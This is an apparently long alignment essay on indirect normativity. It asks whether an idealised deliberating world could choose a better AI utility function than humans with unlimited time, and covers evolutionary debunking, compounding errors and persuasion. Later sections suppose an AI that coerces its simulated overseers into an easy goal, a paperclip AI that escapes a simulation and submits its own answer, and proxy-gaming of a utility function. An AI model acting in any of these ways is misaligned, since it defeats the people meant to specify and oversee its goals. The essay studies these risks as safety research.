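People in online discussions have made a similar suggestion for anyone who has plenty of computing power but doesn't trust their own philosophy, or their AI's. They could simulate thousands of different civilisations and start with the statistics, such as how many think they have solved ethics and how many distinct solutions they have found. They would read the arguments only later, since some might be persuasive for bad reasons. This supports the premise that separate attempts are useful, but the simulations were proposed as a check on real people's conclusions, and real people would still decide what to do with the results.

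### Nobody with a stake in the answer

Humans with unlimited time are safe, but they still have property and rivals, and the utility function they choose will determine who gets what for the rest of history. Suppose two blocs of countries are negotiating over it, and one of them owns nine-tenths of the spacecraft. Another thousand years of discussion might persuade everyone that an equal division of space would be fairer, but the richer bloc would still lose by agreeing to it. With no deadline to force a compromise, that bloc could hold out for as long as it liked.

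*No easy eutopia* gives some reason to doubt that comfort makes people generous. It argues that humanity squandered the chance to create a flourishing world that rising incomes gave it over the last few centuries. Conflict, poverty and subjugation continue, and factory farming gives tens of billions of animals miserable lives every year. The essay suggests that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains to humans. The people who decide how to treat farm animals benefit from cheap meat, and the animals have no say. Many people have heard the arguments against eating meat, and most of them have gone on eating it. This is only weak evidence about the benchmark, because a few centuries of growing wealth are not the same as unlimited time in safety.

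The designers of an idealised world could ensure that no inhabitant gains from one answer over another. In Christiano's 2012 version, H and H's colleagues have unlimited resources and will never live in the world they are deciding about, so they don't need to care who owns the spacecraft. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. But the other constructions mostly lack this advantage. People in the delegation chain are deciding about futures in which they, or people much like them, will live, and the user in QACI is an ordinary person with a job and a family.

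Even H's colleagues, who can have as many houses as they want, would have something to fight over, because they can submit only one answer. A utilitarian and a religious traditionalist may each care more about that answer than about any amount of property. Both may also enjoy being proved right, and people do fall out over purely intellectual questions.

Living in a hypothetical world may also give its inhabitants a new bias. H and the colleagues have a stake in how much hypothetical people matter, so if they decide that the AI should spend half of our resources on people like themselves, we might reasonably suspect self-interest.

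Removing every bias of this kind would mean changing what the inhabitants care about, so the designers would have to decide which attachments count as biases. Most people would remove greed, but fewer would want inhabitants who felt no special concern for their own children.

### Values that evolution did not distort

People can't correct a mistake that they never notice, however much time they have. Human values may contain mistakes of this kind because evolution shaped them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine what this would mean for attempts to give AI systems human preferences.

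They explain the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Then you find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence (and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill:

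1. Natural selection shaped some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. So the values it shaped are unjustified.

Some versions apply to all moral values. Sharon Street, for instance, argues that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that did help them were also the true ones. Dale and Saad cite narrower versions against egoism, the desire for retribution, and the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

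Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial and don't claim that any of them succeeds. But they argue that anyone who wants to align AI with human preferences has to deal with them, because even an unsound argument may make us less confident in our values or cause an AI to change its own. They also think it far from obvious that human preferences are the right target, since some humans are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor.

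The debunking argument doesn't show that we should let someone whose values evolution did not shape choose for us. If you learn that a pill caused your belief about baobabs, you have a reason to stop trusting that belief, but no reason to trust the next person you meet. The other chooser's values will have causes too, and we would need to know that those causes led towards the truth.

Dale and Saad consider an ambitious version of the argument, on which our values are so deeply and generally mistaken that we can't correct them. They argue that telling the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't avoid the problem, because choosing that criterion is itself a value judgement, which the argument also undermines. The same problem applies to designing an idealised world. To describe suitable inhabitants, the designers must decide what makes someone wise or fair, and they have only their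 evolved opinions to go on. Dale and Saad give the example of fairness, which evolution may have favoured because it helped people to cooperate, and note that this could affect which procedures really are fair.

More modest versions make a stronger case for the idealised world. If evolution distorted only some of our values, the designers can use the others to identify the faulty ones, and then describe inhabitants who don't have them. But unhurried humans could use the same sound values to correct themselves, so the idealised world's advantage has to come from faults that people can recognise but can't get rid of. With an optical illusion, for example, you can measure two lines, find that they are the same length, and still see one as longer. If favouritism towards one's own group works the same way, people might spend a million years trying to overcome it without fully succeeding, whereas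 the designers could leave it out from the beginning.

This argument is coherent, but it supports a much narrower advantage than the ambitious version seemed to. It also depends on the designers identifying the fault correctly. Dale and Saad warn that a system may inherit errors from creators who mishandle debunking arguments. Suppose the designers set out to remove favouritism but share the usual human bias against digital minds, and so never consider that digital minds might matter. They could create a world whose inhabitants treat every nationality equally but give digital minds no weight. If they made 101 civilisations to the same design, all 101 might agree that digital minds don't matter.

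The designers could also remove too much. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject prejudice against animals because it stems from tribal instincts, and goes on to reject other beliefs with the same origin, perhaps including justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. A contributor to *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* goes further and describes human values simply as evolutionary psychology, with a well-understood source and a description that fits into a genome of about four gigabytes. If that is all they are, a chooser without our evolutionary history doesn't see human values more clearly than we do. It just has different ones. (Whether different values could still be better depends on moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them.)

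Dale and Saad think that an AI should err towards changing its values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a mistaken change could make a safe AI dangerous, and a correct one would not fix an AI that was already dangerous. They prefer a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which can act only when a large proportion of its members agree. In their toy example, a utilitarian, a deontologist (someone who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against is enough to save the person. The members vote after hearing made-up evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that premature death is bad.

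The parliament relies on the same principle as the 101 civilisations, since members who think differently should fall for different bad arguments. Dale and Saad consider making the members reason separately to avoid groupthink. But when the members disagree, the parliament does nothing, and humans can then replace some of them. The parliament is a way to avoid disasters while people learn more, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that a differently formed mind would choose better than we would.

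### Growing, and going back

In all the main proposals, the chooser can grow wiser or hand the choice to someone wiser. Humans with unlimited time can grow too, but they can't easily reverse the ways they've changed.

Suppose a society decides to raise children in large groups instead of families. After a century, nobody alive remembers growing up in a family. If something valuable has disappeared, there may be no one left who misses it, and those who live there wouldn't think of this as a catastrophe. H could make the experiment safer by saving a copy of the community first. The copy lives in the new way for 500 years while the original stays as it was. Then the original members study the records, talk to their counterparts' descendants, and decide whether to follow them. H could repeat this for a thousand other ways of living. If nobody ever runs the idealised world, the failed experiments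 don't hurt anyone either. (An AI that tried to predict the results with very detailed simulations might lose this benefit, because the simulated people might really suffer.)

Deciding whether an experiment has succeeded is difficult. Suppose one community gets rid of grief. Its descendants say they love one another as much as ever and that anyone who tried their way of life would understand. The original members think the descendants have become shallow. If the original members always have the final say, the community will stop growing quite early, because they will reject anything they can't yet appreciate. But if the descendants decide, nearly every experiment will count as a success, because people usually approve of whatever made them who they are. H could ask people who have gone halfway, but half of the experiment will have changed them too, and someone still has to decide how much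 weight to give their judgement.

Choosing wiser successors is difficult for a related reason, since people who argue well can seem wiser than they are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are wiser than the person choosing, and that all 10 seem wiser, but so do 5% of the other 990. About 60 candidates then seem wiser, and only about one in six of them is. That is still much better than the 1% chance from picking at random, and ordinary generations don't test their successors at all. But handing over to a candidate chosen this way may be worse than not handing over, if the merely persuasive candidates would do more damage than the person choosing.

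### Having all five at once

The advantages can conflict. The 101 civilisations have to stay apart for their errors to be independent, so they can't warn one another about experiments that went badly. They also have to answer the same question, which becomes less likely as they grow. After a million years, one civilisation's answer may depend on concepts that the other 100 don't have, and a majority vote is no use if no two civilisations can agree on the options.

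If the designers remove biases such as greed and favouritism from every civilisation in the same way, any mistake they make in doing so will appear in all 101. They could avoid this by leaving people as they are and starting the civilisations with people from different centuries and cultures, whose local prejudices might then cancel out. But if evolution has given all humans the same moral blind spot, adding more human civilisations won't remove it, and the designers would need at least some choosers with a different origin.

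## The case that it could do no better than humans with unlimited time

Any advantage that would make an idealised world wiser than us is one that its designers can describe, and humans with unlimited time could probably build much of what anyone can describe. If they wanted 101 separate civilisations, or advisers without a trace of favouritism towards their own group, they could set about making them. This is the basis of the reproduction argument against the superiority claim:

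1. Unhurried humans could simulate or build whatever the idealised world contains.
2. They could read the answer that its inhabitants reach.
3. If that answer were better than their own, they would adopt it.
4. So unhurried humans would end up with a utility function at least as good as the idealised world's.

If the argument works, it rules out superiority. It doesn't establish parity, because the idealised world could still choose worse.

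The numbered version is a reconstruction. Christiano and colleagues come closest to it in their appendix on the delegation chain, where they consider the worry that our descendants might be safe and well supplied and still not know what to do. They reply that those descendants can build all kinds of tools, including any AI that people in 2021 might have thought of building, and can grow and change over many generations. They conclude that if those descendants can't solve the problem, there isn't really any hope.

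This is a good reply to someone who would rather use a different method today, since our descendants could use that method too. But it only shows that they would have the means to succeed. They could still choose badly, and the third premise assumes that they wouldn't.

### What they could build

The first premise is easily true of the delegation chain, which consists mostly of people living on under an AI's protection. Humans with unlimited time already live much like that. If they learned to emulate brains, they could also reproduce QACI by resetting the emulated user to the same moment each time and handing over the notes from the previous round.

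Christiano's 2012 version is harder to copy. Physics allows a community of billions of emulated thinkers, but not a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Even if a real civilisation never ran out of energy, its memory would be finite, and a machine with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states. Without outside input, the machine must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. A machine with 10 bits does so within 1,024 steps. A civilisation's computers would take vastly longer, but the emulated person could still finish some searches that they could not.

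Humans with unlimited time might also refuse to build some of the things they could. If they simulated history from 1700 ten thousand times to study the abolition of slavery, in enough detail that the simulated people were conscious, they would be creating ten thousand slave trades. Decent people would probably do without the results.

The second premise raises fewer problems. The idealised world's answer might be too long for anyone to read, or even to fit in the accessible universe. But the AI that has to act on it is a physical machine, so it would have to use a shorter approximation, which people could study instead. People would also need to know when the idealised world's inhabitants had finished. After a million simulated years, the inhabitants might all agree on an answer they would abandon a century later. No general method can predict whether a computation will ever end, but people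 with unlimited time can at least keep waiting.

### Every utility function on one list

Humans with unlimited time may not even need a simulation to produce the idealised world's utility function. To build a utility function into an AI, someone has to write it down, and a computer stores it as a string of ones and zeros. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and some are gibberish or describe the same function as others, so there are at most 2^n utility functions of that length. A very short program can list every string of any given length, such as the eight three-bit strings from 000 to 111, and the list will include the idealised world's choice if it has that length.

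Nobody could print the whole list for any interesting n. With n = 400, which is about 50 characters of text, the list has more entries than the maximum number of operations Lloyd calculates the universe could have performed so far. But any one entry is only n bits long. If the idealised world chose a function a gigabyte long, humans with unlimited time could store it on a memory stick.

The list therefore contains the function people want, but they lack a way to recognise it. It also contains a function that is maximised by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces and, for every good function, n copies with one digit wrong.

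Someone going through the list of utility functions gets no sign when they reach the best one. By contrast, someone who has forgotten the six-digit code to a safe can try all million codes in under four months, at ten seconds a try, and will know when they've found the right one because the door will open. Picking one of the list's 2^n entries takes n bits of information, and the list provides none of them, since it would look the same whichever entry was best.

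The information has to come from people's judgement. If they could always tell which half of the remaining list held the best function, they would need only n such judgements to find it. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so at one judgement a second they would finish in about 250 years, which is negligible when time is unlimited. But they would have to be extremely reliable. If they went wrong once in a billion judgements on average, their chance of making all 8 billion without a mistake would be about e^(−8), or one in 3,000. They could catch careless slips by repeating each judgement, but if they shared a blind spot they would give the same wrong answer every time.

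### Recognising a better answer

Whether people would recognise a better answer depends partly on how far it is from what they already think. Yudkowsky distinguishes three distances. At a short distance, you would readily agree with the answer once someone explained it. At a medium distance, you would need a long education and a lot of argument before the answer seemed very obvious. At a long distance, your present self would find the answer incomprehensible, rather than outrageous or annoying.

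Unlimited time should be enough for humans to cover the medium distances. It might be enough for the long ones too, if people can break them into stages, with each generation educating the next until someone understands. The people at the end might be as unlike us as the inhabitants of any idealised world, but the benchmark allows people to change. However, the early generations would have to start in that direction without being able to understand why the last stages were worth reaching, and they might reasonably go somewhere else.

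Yudkowsky thinks he may have values that he doesn't yet realise he has but "would acknowledge if shown". If every improvement on our values is like this, the third premise holds. But he also describes a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. With unlimited time, and no deadline or disaster to make it reconsider, a society could behave like this Fred for ever, for example if it treated doubts about its founding religion as a sin.

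*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes a more hopeful possibility, using the analogy of a landscape where better utility functions are on higher ground. A traveller who has stopped on a small hill might see a beacon on the highest peak and be drawn towards it. If the best utility function stands out like that, almost anyone would find it given enough time, and humans with unlimited time would certainly recognise it when the idealised world showed it to them.

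The post accepts that this may be true but argues against betting the future of sentient life on it. One reason for doubt is that people have to judge other utility functions by the values they already hold. If they care only about humans, a function that also gives weight to animals may look worse than the one they have, because it spends resources on creatures they think don't matter. The loss from settling on the wrong function may also be large. As the post points out, an AI that optimises hard for an approximately correct utility function can produce a very different world from one that optimises hard for the correct one.

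The reproduction argument works only if people reject worse answers as well as accept better ones. Otherwise, persuasive arguments might lead them to swap a good utility function for a bad one. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advert for you to watch. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them. When you review your reasoning, you can't find anything wrong with it.

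Their suggested defence is to compare yourself with the people you might have become if you'd watched other adverts that seemed just as harmless beforehand. Nearly all of them think a world full of paperclips would be bad, so your different conclusion looks like a fluke or the result of manipulation. Humans with unlimited time could test the idealised world's answer in the same way, by having many communities consider it under slightly different conditions. If only one community found it convincing, the others would have a reason to be suspicious.

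Christiano and colleagues think this idea needs much more work, and they describe a case in which it fails. In their example, people reason well only in ordinary air, and in almost any other mixture of gases they go mad too gradually for anyone to notice. Most versions of you would then be mad, so comparing them would make the sane one look like the anomaly. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like the ones humans are adapted to.

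That caution is sensible, but it would also count against a good answer from an idealised world. A world with an unlimited computer and no rivals is very far from the conditions humans are adapted to. If its inhabitants reached a better answer because of those advantages, and people in more ordinary conditions kept rejecting it, careful humans would side with the majority.

### What they could choose and what they would choose

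One reading of the superiority claim is that the idealised world would choose a better utility function than any that humans with unlimited time could choose. This is nearly impossible, because a human could type in whatever function the idealised world chose, even if only by accident.

On another reading, the claim is that the idealised world would choose a better function than the one unhurried humans would actually settle on. This remains an open question, because having a function within reach doesn't mean that anyone will choose it. Suppose that the deliberations of unhurried humans depend on historical accidents, such as which moral philosopher becomes famous first, and that they have three possible results:

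| Quality of the final choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| 95 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.3 |

The humans could get 95 at best, but on average they would get 0.1 × 95 + 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 66.5. An idealised world that reliably chose a function worth 75 would beat that average but do worse than the humans 70% of the time. So even on this reading, we have to specify whether "better" means better on average or better more often than not.

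MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) separates how hard it is to reach a very good future from whether most people will aim at the good. One of the essays, *No easy eutopia*, compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. It defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a near-best future as one with at least 90% of that value. Humanity could achieve the best feasible future, but we should expect things to go less well 9,999 times out of 10,000. Those odds are for our actual situation, including its dangers. Humans with unlimited time should have better odds, but they could still fail to reach a near-best future.

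A defender of the reproduction argument might say that people with unlimited time would eventually do anything they could do. If they kept changing their minds at random, they would at some point choose the best utility function on the list. But they would later abandon it unless they recognised it as the best.

### Solving the problem here

The critic in the 2012 discussion who compared Christiano's proposal to building a city on the moon thought that real people should do the work themselves instead of creating many emulations to do it. The critic wanted researchers to find out how human brains make decisions, revise that decision procedure by its own standards so that it became the one people would wish to have, and build the result into an AI. This might take a generation of work in several disciplines. The critic complained that Christiano's proposal left the details of all three steps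 unspecified.

The critic illustrated the direct approach with *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that neuroscientists often study. To make an AI that served these worms, we would find out how a worm makes decisions, work out how to combine the interests of many worms, and build the AI. The critic thought humans were a much harder case but didn't see why the difference would require us to delegate the work to emulations. But unlike worms, people have opinions about how their decision procedures should be revised, and they often disagree, so somebody has to judge which revisions are improvements.

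Defenders replied that the AI could act on a guess about what the emulations would decide. They argued that a strong AI should be able to make such guesses, since people can make educated guesses about what they themselves will think tomorrow. One defender would switch to the direct approach if it turned out to be more promising, but thought that only the indirect one had a workable plan so far.

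These are good answers for people who are short of time, and the critic conceded that delegation could make sense for a research group that had enormous computing power and was in a desperate race. But humans with unlimited time could spend a generation on the neuroscience and ten thousand years arguing about the revisions, and the defenders don't identify any ability that the emulations would have and those humans would lack. The critic therefore seems to be right about what real people could achieve with unlimited time. This doesn't settle whether they would revise their values as well as the emulations would, because judging revisions requires the ability to recognise improvements, which the reproduction argument assumes.

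Another participant in the discussion worried that the emulated person would need to be above some threshold of intelligence. A village fool would fail, and it isn't obvious that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. The same threshold would apply to unhurried humans. If an idealised world contains only people like us, it is hard to see why they would be above the threshold if we are below it. Actual humanity might even have an advantage, since it starts with billions of people rather than the one in Christiano's version.

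### Answers that nobody could check

The limits of physics don't fully rule out the claim that an idealised world could choose better. If finding the best utility function took a search that no physical machine could finish, humans with unlimited time could neither repeat the search nor check the result. But they could still adopt the result without seeing it, by writing down a definition like Christiano's and telling their AI to pursue whatever the people in the world it describes would choose. The AI would have to guess what that was, but so would any other AI that used the same definition.

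Humans with unlimited time could therefore match even an idealised world with an infinite computer, provided that they were willing to trust it. They might well not be, because although people with very little time may accept a utility function without examining it, people with unlimited time would probably want to see the one that will govern their future. If they insisted on understanding it first, they would be limited to functions that a physical civilisation can find and check.

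The two groups might also accept different answers because real people have to deal with one another's refusals. Yudkowsky suggests that in everyday life, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too ready to interfere. Suppose unhurried humans follow this rule, and a third of them understand the case for a new utility function but reject it. The others might look for a compromise, or wait another thousand years and ask again. In Christiano's 2012 version, the emulated person can ask any number of colleagues for advice and then submit an answer that a third of them reject. If the objectors are wrong, that answer may be better than the one unhurried humans would choose, even though those humans had considered it too.

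## What matching our own best choice requires, and how an idealised world could fall short

Even if humans with unlimited time could copy a good answer from an idealised world, the idealised world might not have one. The parity claim, W = H, says that its choice (W) would be as good as theirs (H). Nobody would complain if the idealised world did slightly better, though, so the condition worth testing is

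W ≥ H

Neither number is fixed in advance. In the earlier example, the humans ended up with a utility function worth 95, 80 or 30 (with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3), or 66.5 on average. An idealised world might match their average, their worst result or the best they could have chosen, and it can pass one of these tests while failing another:

| Idealised world | Possible results | Average | Matches the humans' average (66.5)? | Matches their worst (30)? | Matches their best (95)? |
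|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 with probability 0.8, 0 with probability 0.2 | 72 | Yes | No | No |
| Steady | Always 60 | 60 | No | Yes | No |
| Exact copy of the humans | Same as theirs | 66.5 | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the exact copy might not get the same result as the humans. If the two choose independently, the copy does worse 27% of the time, better 27% and equally well the other 46%. To match the humans' best result, a world would have to return a function worth 95 every time.

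Which test to use depends on how far you trust the numbers. If they already measure everything that matters, a higher average is better by definition, so the bold world is better. But if someone has underestimated how bad a zero is, the average is misleading and the worst case matters too. Christiano's 2012 standard, that a goal should not obviously lead to terrible consequences, concerns the worst case and doesn't compare the world with humans. A world that always chose a function worth 40 might meet it and still fall far below the humans' average.

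### Copying people who are up to the job

An exact copy of humanity would match humanity on average, but none of the constructions contains one. Christiano's 2012 version starts from one emulated brain, and QACI from one user. If that person is dogmatic, they will probably invite colleagues who share the dogma, whereas humanity includes billions of people who would object.

The emulation could also be slightly wrong. Flipping a few random bits in a computer's memory usually stops the computer from doing anything useful, and a small mistake in a model of a brain might be just as damaging. Christiano replied in an online discussion that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a faulty model soon makes bad predictions about the person and the designers can discard it. That seems right for faults that affect ordinary behaviour. But a model could fit every scan and still go wrong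 after 300 years with an unlimited computer, and no scan could reveal this because nobody has ever been in that situation.

The person also needs more ability than the least capable humans have, and nobody knows how much more. One defender of QACI thought that unlimited attempts would make up for limited ability, because they would eventually produce something decent, but admitted to assuming that a human-level intelligence can solve the problem at all. Unlimited attempts don't help much, since someone still has to pick out the good one. The user, who remembers nothing between rounds, would have to recognise it in a single day.

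Christiano's emulated person has an easier job, because they only need to know their limits and choose wiser colleagues. People do something similar when they choose a surgeon, but they can rely on qualifications, reputations and other patients' experiences. The emulated person would begin with none of these.

### Knowing about the actual world

A good choice may depend on facts that take time to discover, such as whether other civilisations live in the galaxies humanity could reach. Humans with unlimited time can send probes and wait for the results. QACI's user relives the same day, so even a billion rounds won't reveal the result of a week-long experiment unless the user can simulate it. Christiano's emulated person can simulate entire universes, but many of those could contain the same brain scan and differ in what other civilisations exist, so the person can't tell from the scan alone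 which universe is ours.

The idealised world can partly deal with this by giving a conditional answer, such as "share the galaxies if someone else lives there, and otherwise settle them". The AI then finds out which condition holds. This works only for questions that the inhabitants think of asking. People writing a conditional plan for the whole future in 1900 would have had no reason to include a clause on digital minds, and the inhabitants of an idealised world could miss something comparable. Humans living through the future would come across what the plan had missed and could then change their plans.

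### Minds in unfamiliar conditions

Christiano came to worry that hypothetical people very unlike us might reach bad conclusions, and Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* gives a reason to take this seriously. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them, and under distributional shift, when conditions differ from those they learned from. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. *Human safety problem*, a collection of notes on this idea, quotes a comparison of humans to a badly designed AI that counts as safe only because it did well on tests covering a small range of situations.

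Fairness is a good example, because people's sense of fair voting developed in a world where nobody could copy themselves. Suppose the emulated person and 99 colleagues decide things by majority. If one of them makes 100 copies of herself, she and her copies have 101 votes against 99. The others could rule that copies share one vote. But a copy who has lived separately for a century may have come to disagree with her, and it's unclear whether that copy should still have a hundredth of a vote. With an unlimited computer, a faction can take over this way in an afternoon. Real people may face this problem one day too, but hardware costs money, so the first such faction would probably be small and the rest of the world could respond to it.

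Humans with unlimited time will also face conditions that nobody has experienced. Christiano and colleagues expect a slow, cautious path and fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, as long as no intelligent adversary is trying to exploit people's confusion. For example, an AI could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to introduce them gradually. An idealised world could also change slowly, but nothing would force it to, and its designers couldn't step in if it changed quickly.

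In another online discussion, a critic argued that these dangers rule out indirect normativity as a definition of human values. We can already describe ways the process could fail, such as social pressure, or people becoming twisted in an environment meant to be ideal. If we can say that the process might give the wrong answer, the critic said, its answer can't be what we mean by the right one. A defender replied that the people inside can see these dangers too, and could quarantine part of their world, study it from outside, and prevent any failure they anticipated.

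The critic doubted that they would anticipate enough of these problems. The critic had thought of some of them, but other people might miss them or notice them only after altering their own minds. Including many different people would help, but it would also make social failures more likely. I side with the defender on faults that leave people's judgement intact and with the critic on faults that damage it, because people whose judgement has gone wrong may not notice that anything needs preventing.

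One proposal for making quarantine work shows why quarantine is difficult. A supervisor asks many copies of herself to enter a locked room and pursue a risky line of thought. They write down their conclusion, and she reads it only if all of them pass a lie-detector test while denying that they met any dangerous ideas. The test would catch a copy who was hiding a dangerous idea, but a copy who had been completely convinced by the idea would no longer think it dangerous and would pass.

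### Persuasion nobody intended

The viewer of the paperclip marketer's advert would also pass that lie-detector test, because they would have found nothing wrong with their own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues suggest averaging over the people the viewer could have become after other adverts, but this remedy relies on manipulation being rare. If one advert in 1,000 converts its viewer, the pro-paperclip verdict gets a weight of 0.001, but if the marketer wrote 900 of the 1,000, it gets 0.9 and the average favours paperclips.

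The remedy is also demanding for the AI, which must be about as good as the marketer at predicting how people will react to each advert. It must then consider what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues think that questions about what would have happened may remain an open problem even if AI systems learn to report honestly what they know.

An idealised world has no marketers outside it, but its inhabitants could do the marketer's work by accident. Suppose the emulated person has the computer generate a billion moral arguments, tests them on simulated readers, and studies the most convincing one. This process selects as carefully as the marketer does, and it will favour any argument that exploits a weakness in human reasoning. Averaging may not help, because slightly different versions of the emulated person might run the same search and find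 the same argument. Real philosophers try far fewer arguments, so they are less likely to find one that is both irresistible and wrong.

### Errors that build up

The chance that a long process never goes permanently wrong is

P(no permanent error) = (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of such an error at each step and n is the number of steps. With p at 0.1%, the earlier example gave about 37% for 1,000 steps. For 10,000 steps, which is 27 years of daily handovers, the chance is 0.0045%, or about one in 22,000. To have a 90% chance of surviving a million steps, a process would need an error rate of about one in ten million per step.

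Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, and that people in the delegation chain can still grow and learn as cautiously as they would have without an AI.

If this is correct, it supports parity but isn't very reassuring. An idealised world and unhurried humans with the same error rate and the same number of steps would both fail almost every time, and W would still match H on average. The idealised world does worse if its steps are riskier than ordinary days, or if it takes many more steps than the humans do. Both could be true of QACI, because someone handed a gigabyte of notes they don't remember writing has lost more than someone who has slept for a night, and the user might go through billions of rounds.

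The formula assumes that nobody ever repairs an error. Suppose instead that a process which has gone wrong has a chance r of getting back on course at each step. Over a long period, the share of time it spends on course approaches

r / (p + r)

With p at 0.1% and r at 1%, that is about 91%, and it stays there however many steps follow. If r is 10%, it rises to 99%. So a civilisation that makes frequent mistakes can still do well if it's fairly good at noticing them. But some errors, such as the belief that doubt is sinful, prevent their own repair. If one error in a hundred is like this, the chance of avoiding all such errors is about 90% over 10,000 steps, but only about one in 22,000 over a million.

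Duplication also protects against accidents. A reader of Leake's proposal imagined that, after millions of rounds, the user might be hit by a truck on a walk, or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and type gibberish that the AI then reads as mathematics. Leake suggested having 1,000 copies of the user answer slightly different versions of each question, and ignoring any garbled or missing answers. With only three copies, if each has a 0.1% chance of an accident per round and two sound answers are enough, the chance of a failed round drops to about three in a million. The chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is then 97%, compared with 0.0045% with a single copy.

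The same reader suggested that, during the simulated day, someone else might build an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It could realise that it was in a simulation, take over the user's computer and submit its own answer. Leake hoped this wouldn't happen on that particular day, and thought that having 1,000 users probably wouldn't help, since such an AI could take over all their computers.

Unhurried humans get a lot of duplication without having to arrange it, because they live in many countries and belong to traditions that disagree. They can also learn what earlier generations would have thought of them by rereading old books. The emulated person could arrange all of this, but the designers have to hope that person does so before the first serious mistake.

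### Knowing when to stop

If reflection both improves an answer and risks ruining it, more isn't always better. Suppose people begin with an answer worth 0, and each year of thought closes 1% of the remaining gap to a perfect 100. Each year also carries a 0.01% chance of a permanent error that leaves them with nothing. After t years, the expected quality is

100 × (1 − 0.99^t) × 0.9999^t

This is about 63 after 100 years and about 95 after 460, which is the best time to stop. After 10,000 years it is down to 37.

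Nobody would know these rates in practice. One suggestion from online discussions is to let the deliberation run until we'd expect people's views to have stopped changing, but views would also stop changing in a society that punishes new ideas. The people who decide when to stop may also have gone wrong already, in which case they'll be satisfied with a bad answer.

Unhurried humans have the same problem in a milder form. They can try part of an answer, for instance in one city for a century, and keep thinking while they watch the results. An idealised world eventually has to submit a final answer, and nobody inside can see what happens when the AI acts on it. If the world stops too early, the answer contains mistakes that another century might have removed.

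### An AI with influence over its own goal

In Christiano's 2012 version, the AI might steer the people inside towards an easy goal by how it behaves when they simulate it. Suppose the AI will behave well if they return the highest possible number no matter what it does, and will otherwise cause as much trouble as it can. They simulate it, discover this, and give in. The AI never has to send them a message, because they can predict what it will do. The participant who raised this worry in the 2012 discussion came to consider it a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of answer the hypothetical people return.

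Another participant replied that the process should take no input and return its result blindly, and that nobody inside should run this AI or any other dangerous one. The usual precaution is to keep a dangerous AI in a box, but here the people are in the box and should keep the AI out. The AI is supposed to affect the number they return, by acting well in our world, but not their decision about how that number will depend on its actions.

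Others expected the people inside to relax this rule eventually. Once they knew how to study the AI safely, they might want to predict how it would respond to various goals, so they could pick one that made it rebuild itself as a better AI. The rule is therefore a precaution for the early stages, and it works only if the people can tell when those stages end.

Taking no input protects the process from the AI, but it also keeps out news about the actual world, so the process has less information about the people it is deciding for. Unhurried humans can avoid this trade-off by choosing their utility function before they build a powerful AI.

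People in the delegation chain live alongside the AI, so they can't isolate themselves from it. To address this, Christiano and colleagues propose having someone from outside each future judge it, which removes the AI's reason to make the inhabitants easy to please. They acknowledge that this creates a new problem, because the judge may want different things from everyone who lives there. A judge who values solitude could give a low rating to a crowded, sociable future whose inhabitants have good reasons to love it.

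### Keeping the answer's meaning

The AI also has to understand the answer as the people who wrote it did. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, whereas people think of solid objects that persist. If you ask whether this is the chair you were sitting on a minute ago, the AI should say yes if it is and no if someone has secretly swapped it for an identical one, even though the AI's own description of the world contains no chairs.

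Concepts that are partly mistaken are harder to translate. In another of their examples, people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and the AI knows about viruses. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the virus causes the pattern of illness that people have noticed. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say there was no miasma, although the people would probably suspect it.

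After the inhabitants of an idealised world have thought for a million years, their most important concepts might be unfamiliar to us. Some might be like miasma, useful to them but without an exact counterpart in our world. Suppose their utility function rewards a pattern of brain activity because, in their world, only people with deep friendships have it. An AI in our world might find a way to produce that pattern in people who have no friends.

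Christiano and colleagues suggest tracing where things come from. A strawberry that an AI assembled atom by atom may or may not count as a strawberry, but it has an odd history. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Tracing origins might also expose the artificial brain activity. It wouldn't help with something the idealised world had invented, because nothing in our past would count as the genuine version.

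The 2012 construction avoids part of this problem because the people inside watch a simulation of our world and return a number, so the AI doesn't have to interpret their vocabulary. But they need to be watching the right world, which brings back the difficulty of telling ours from others like it. Humans with unlimited time would also have to explain themselves to an AI, but they could test their utility function on something small first and correct the AI when it misunderstood them.

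### Mistakes that appear after the handover

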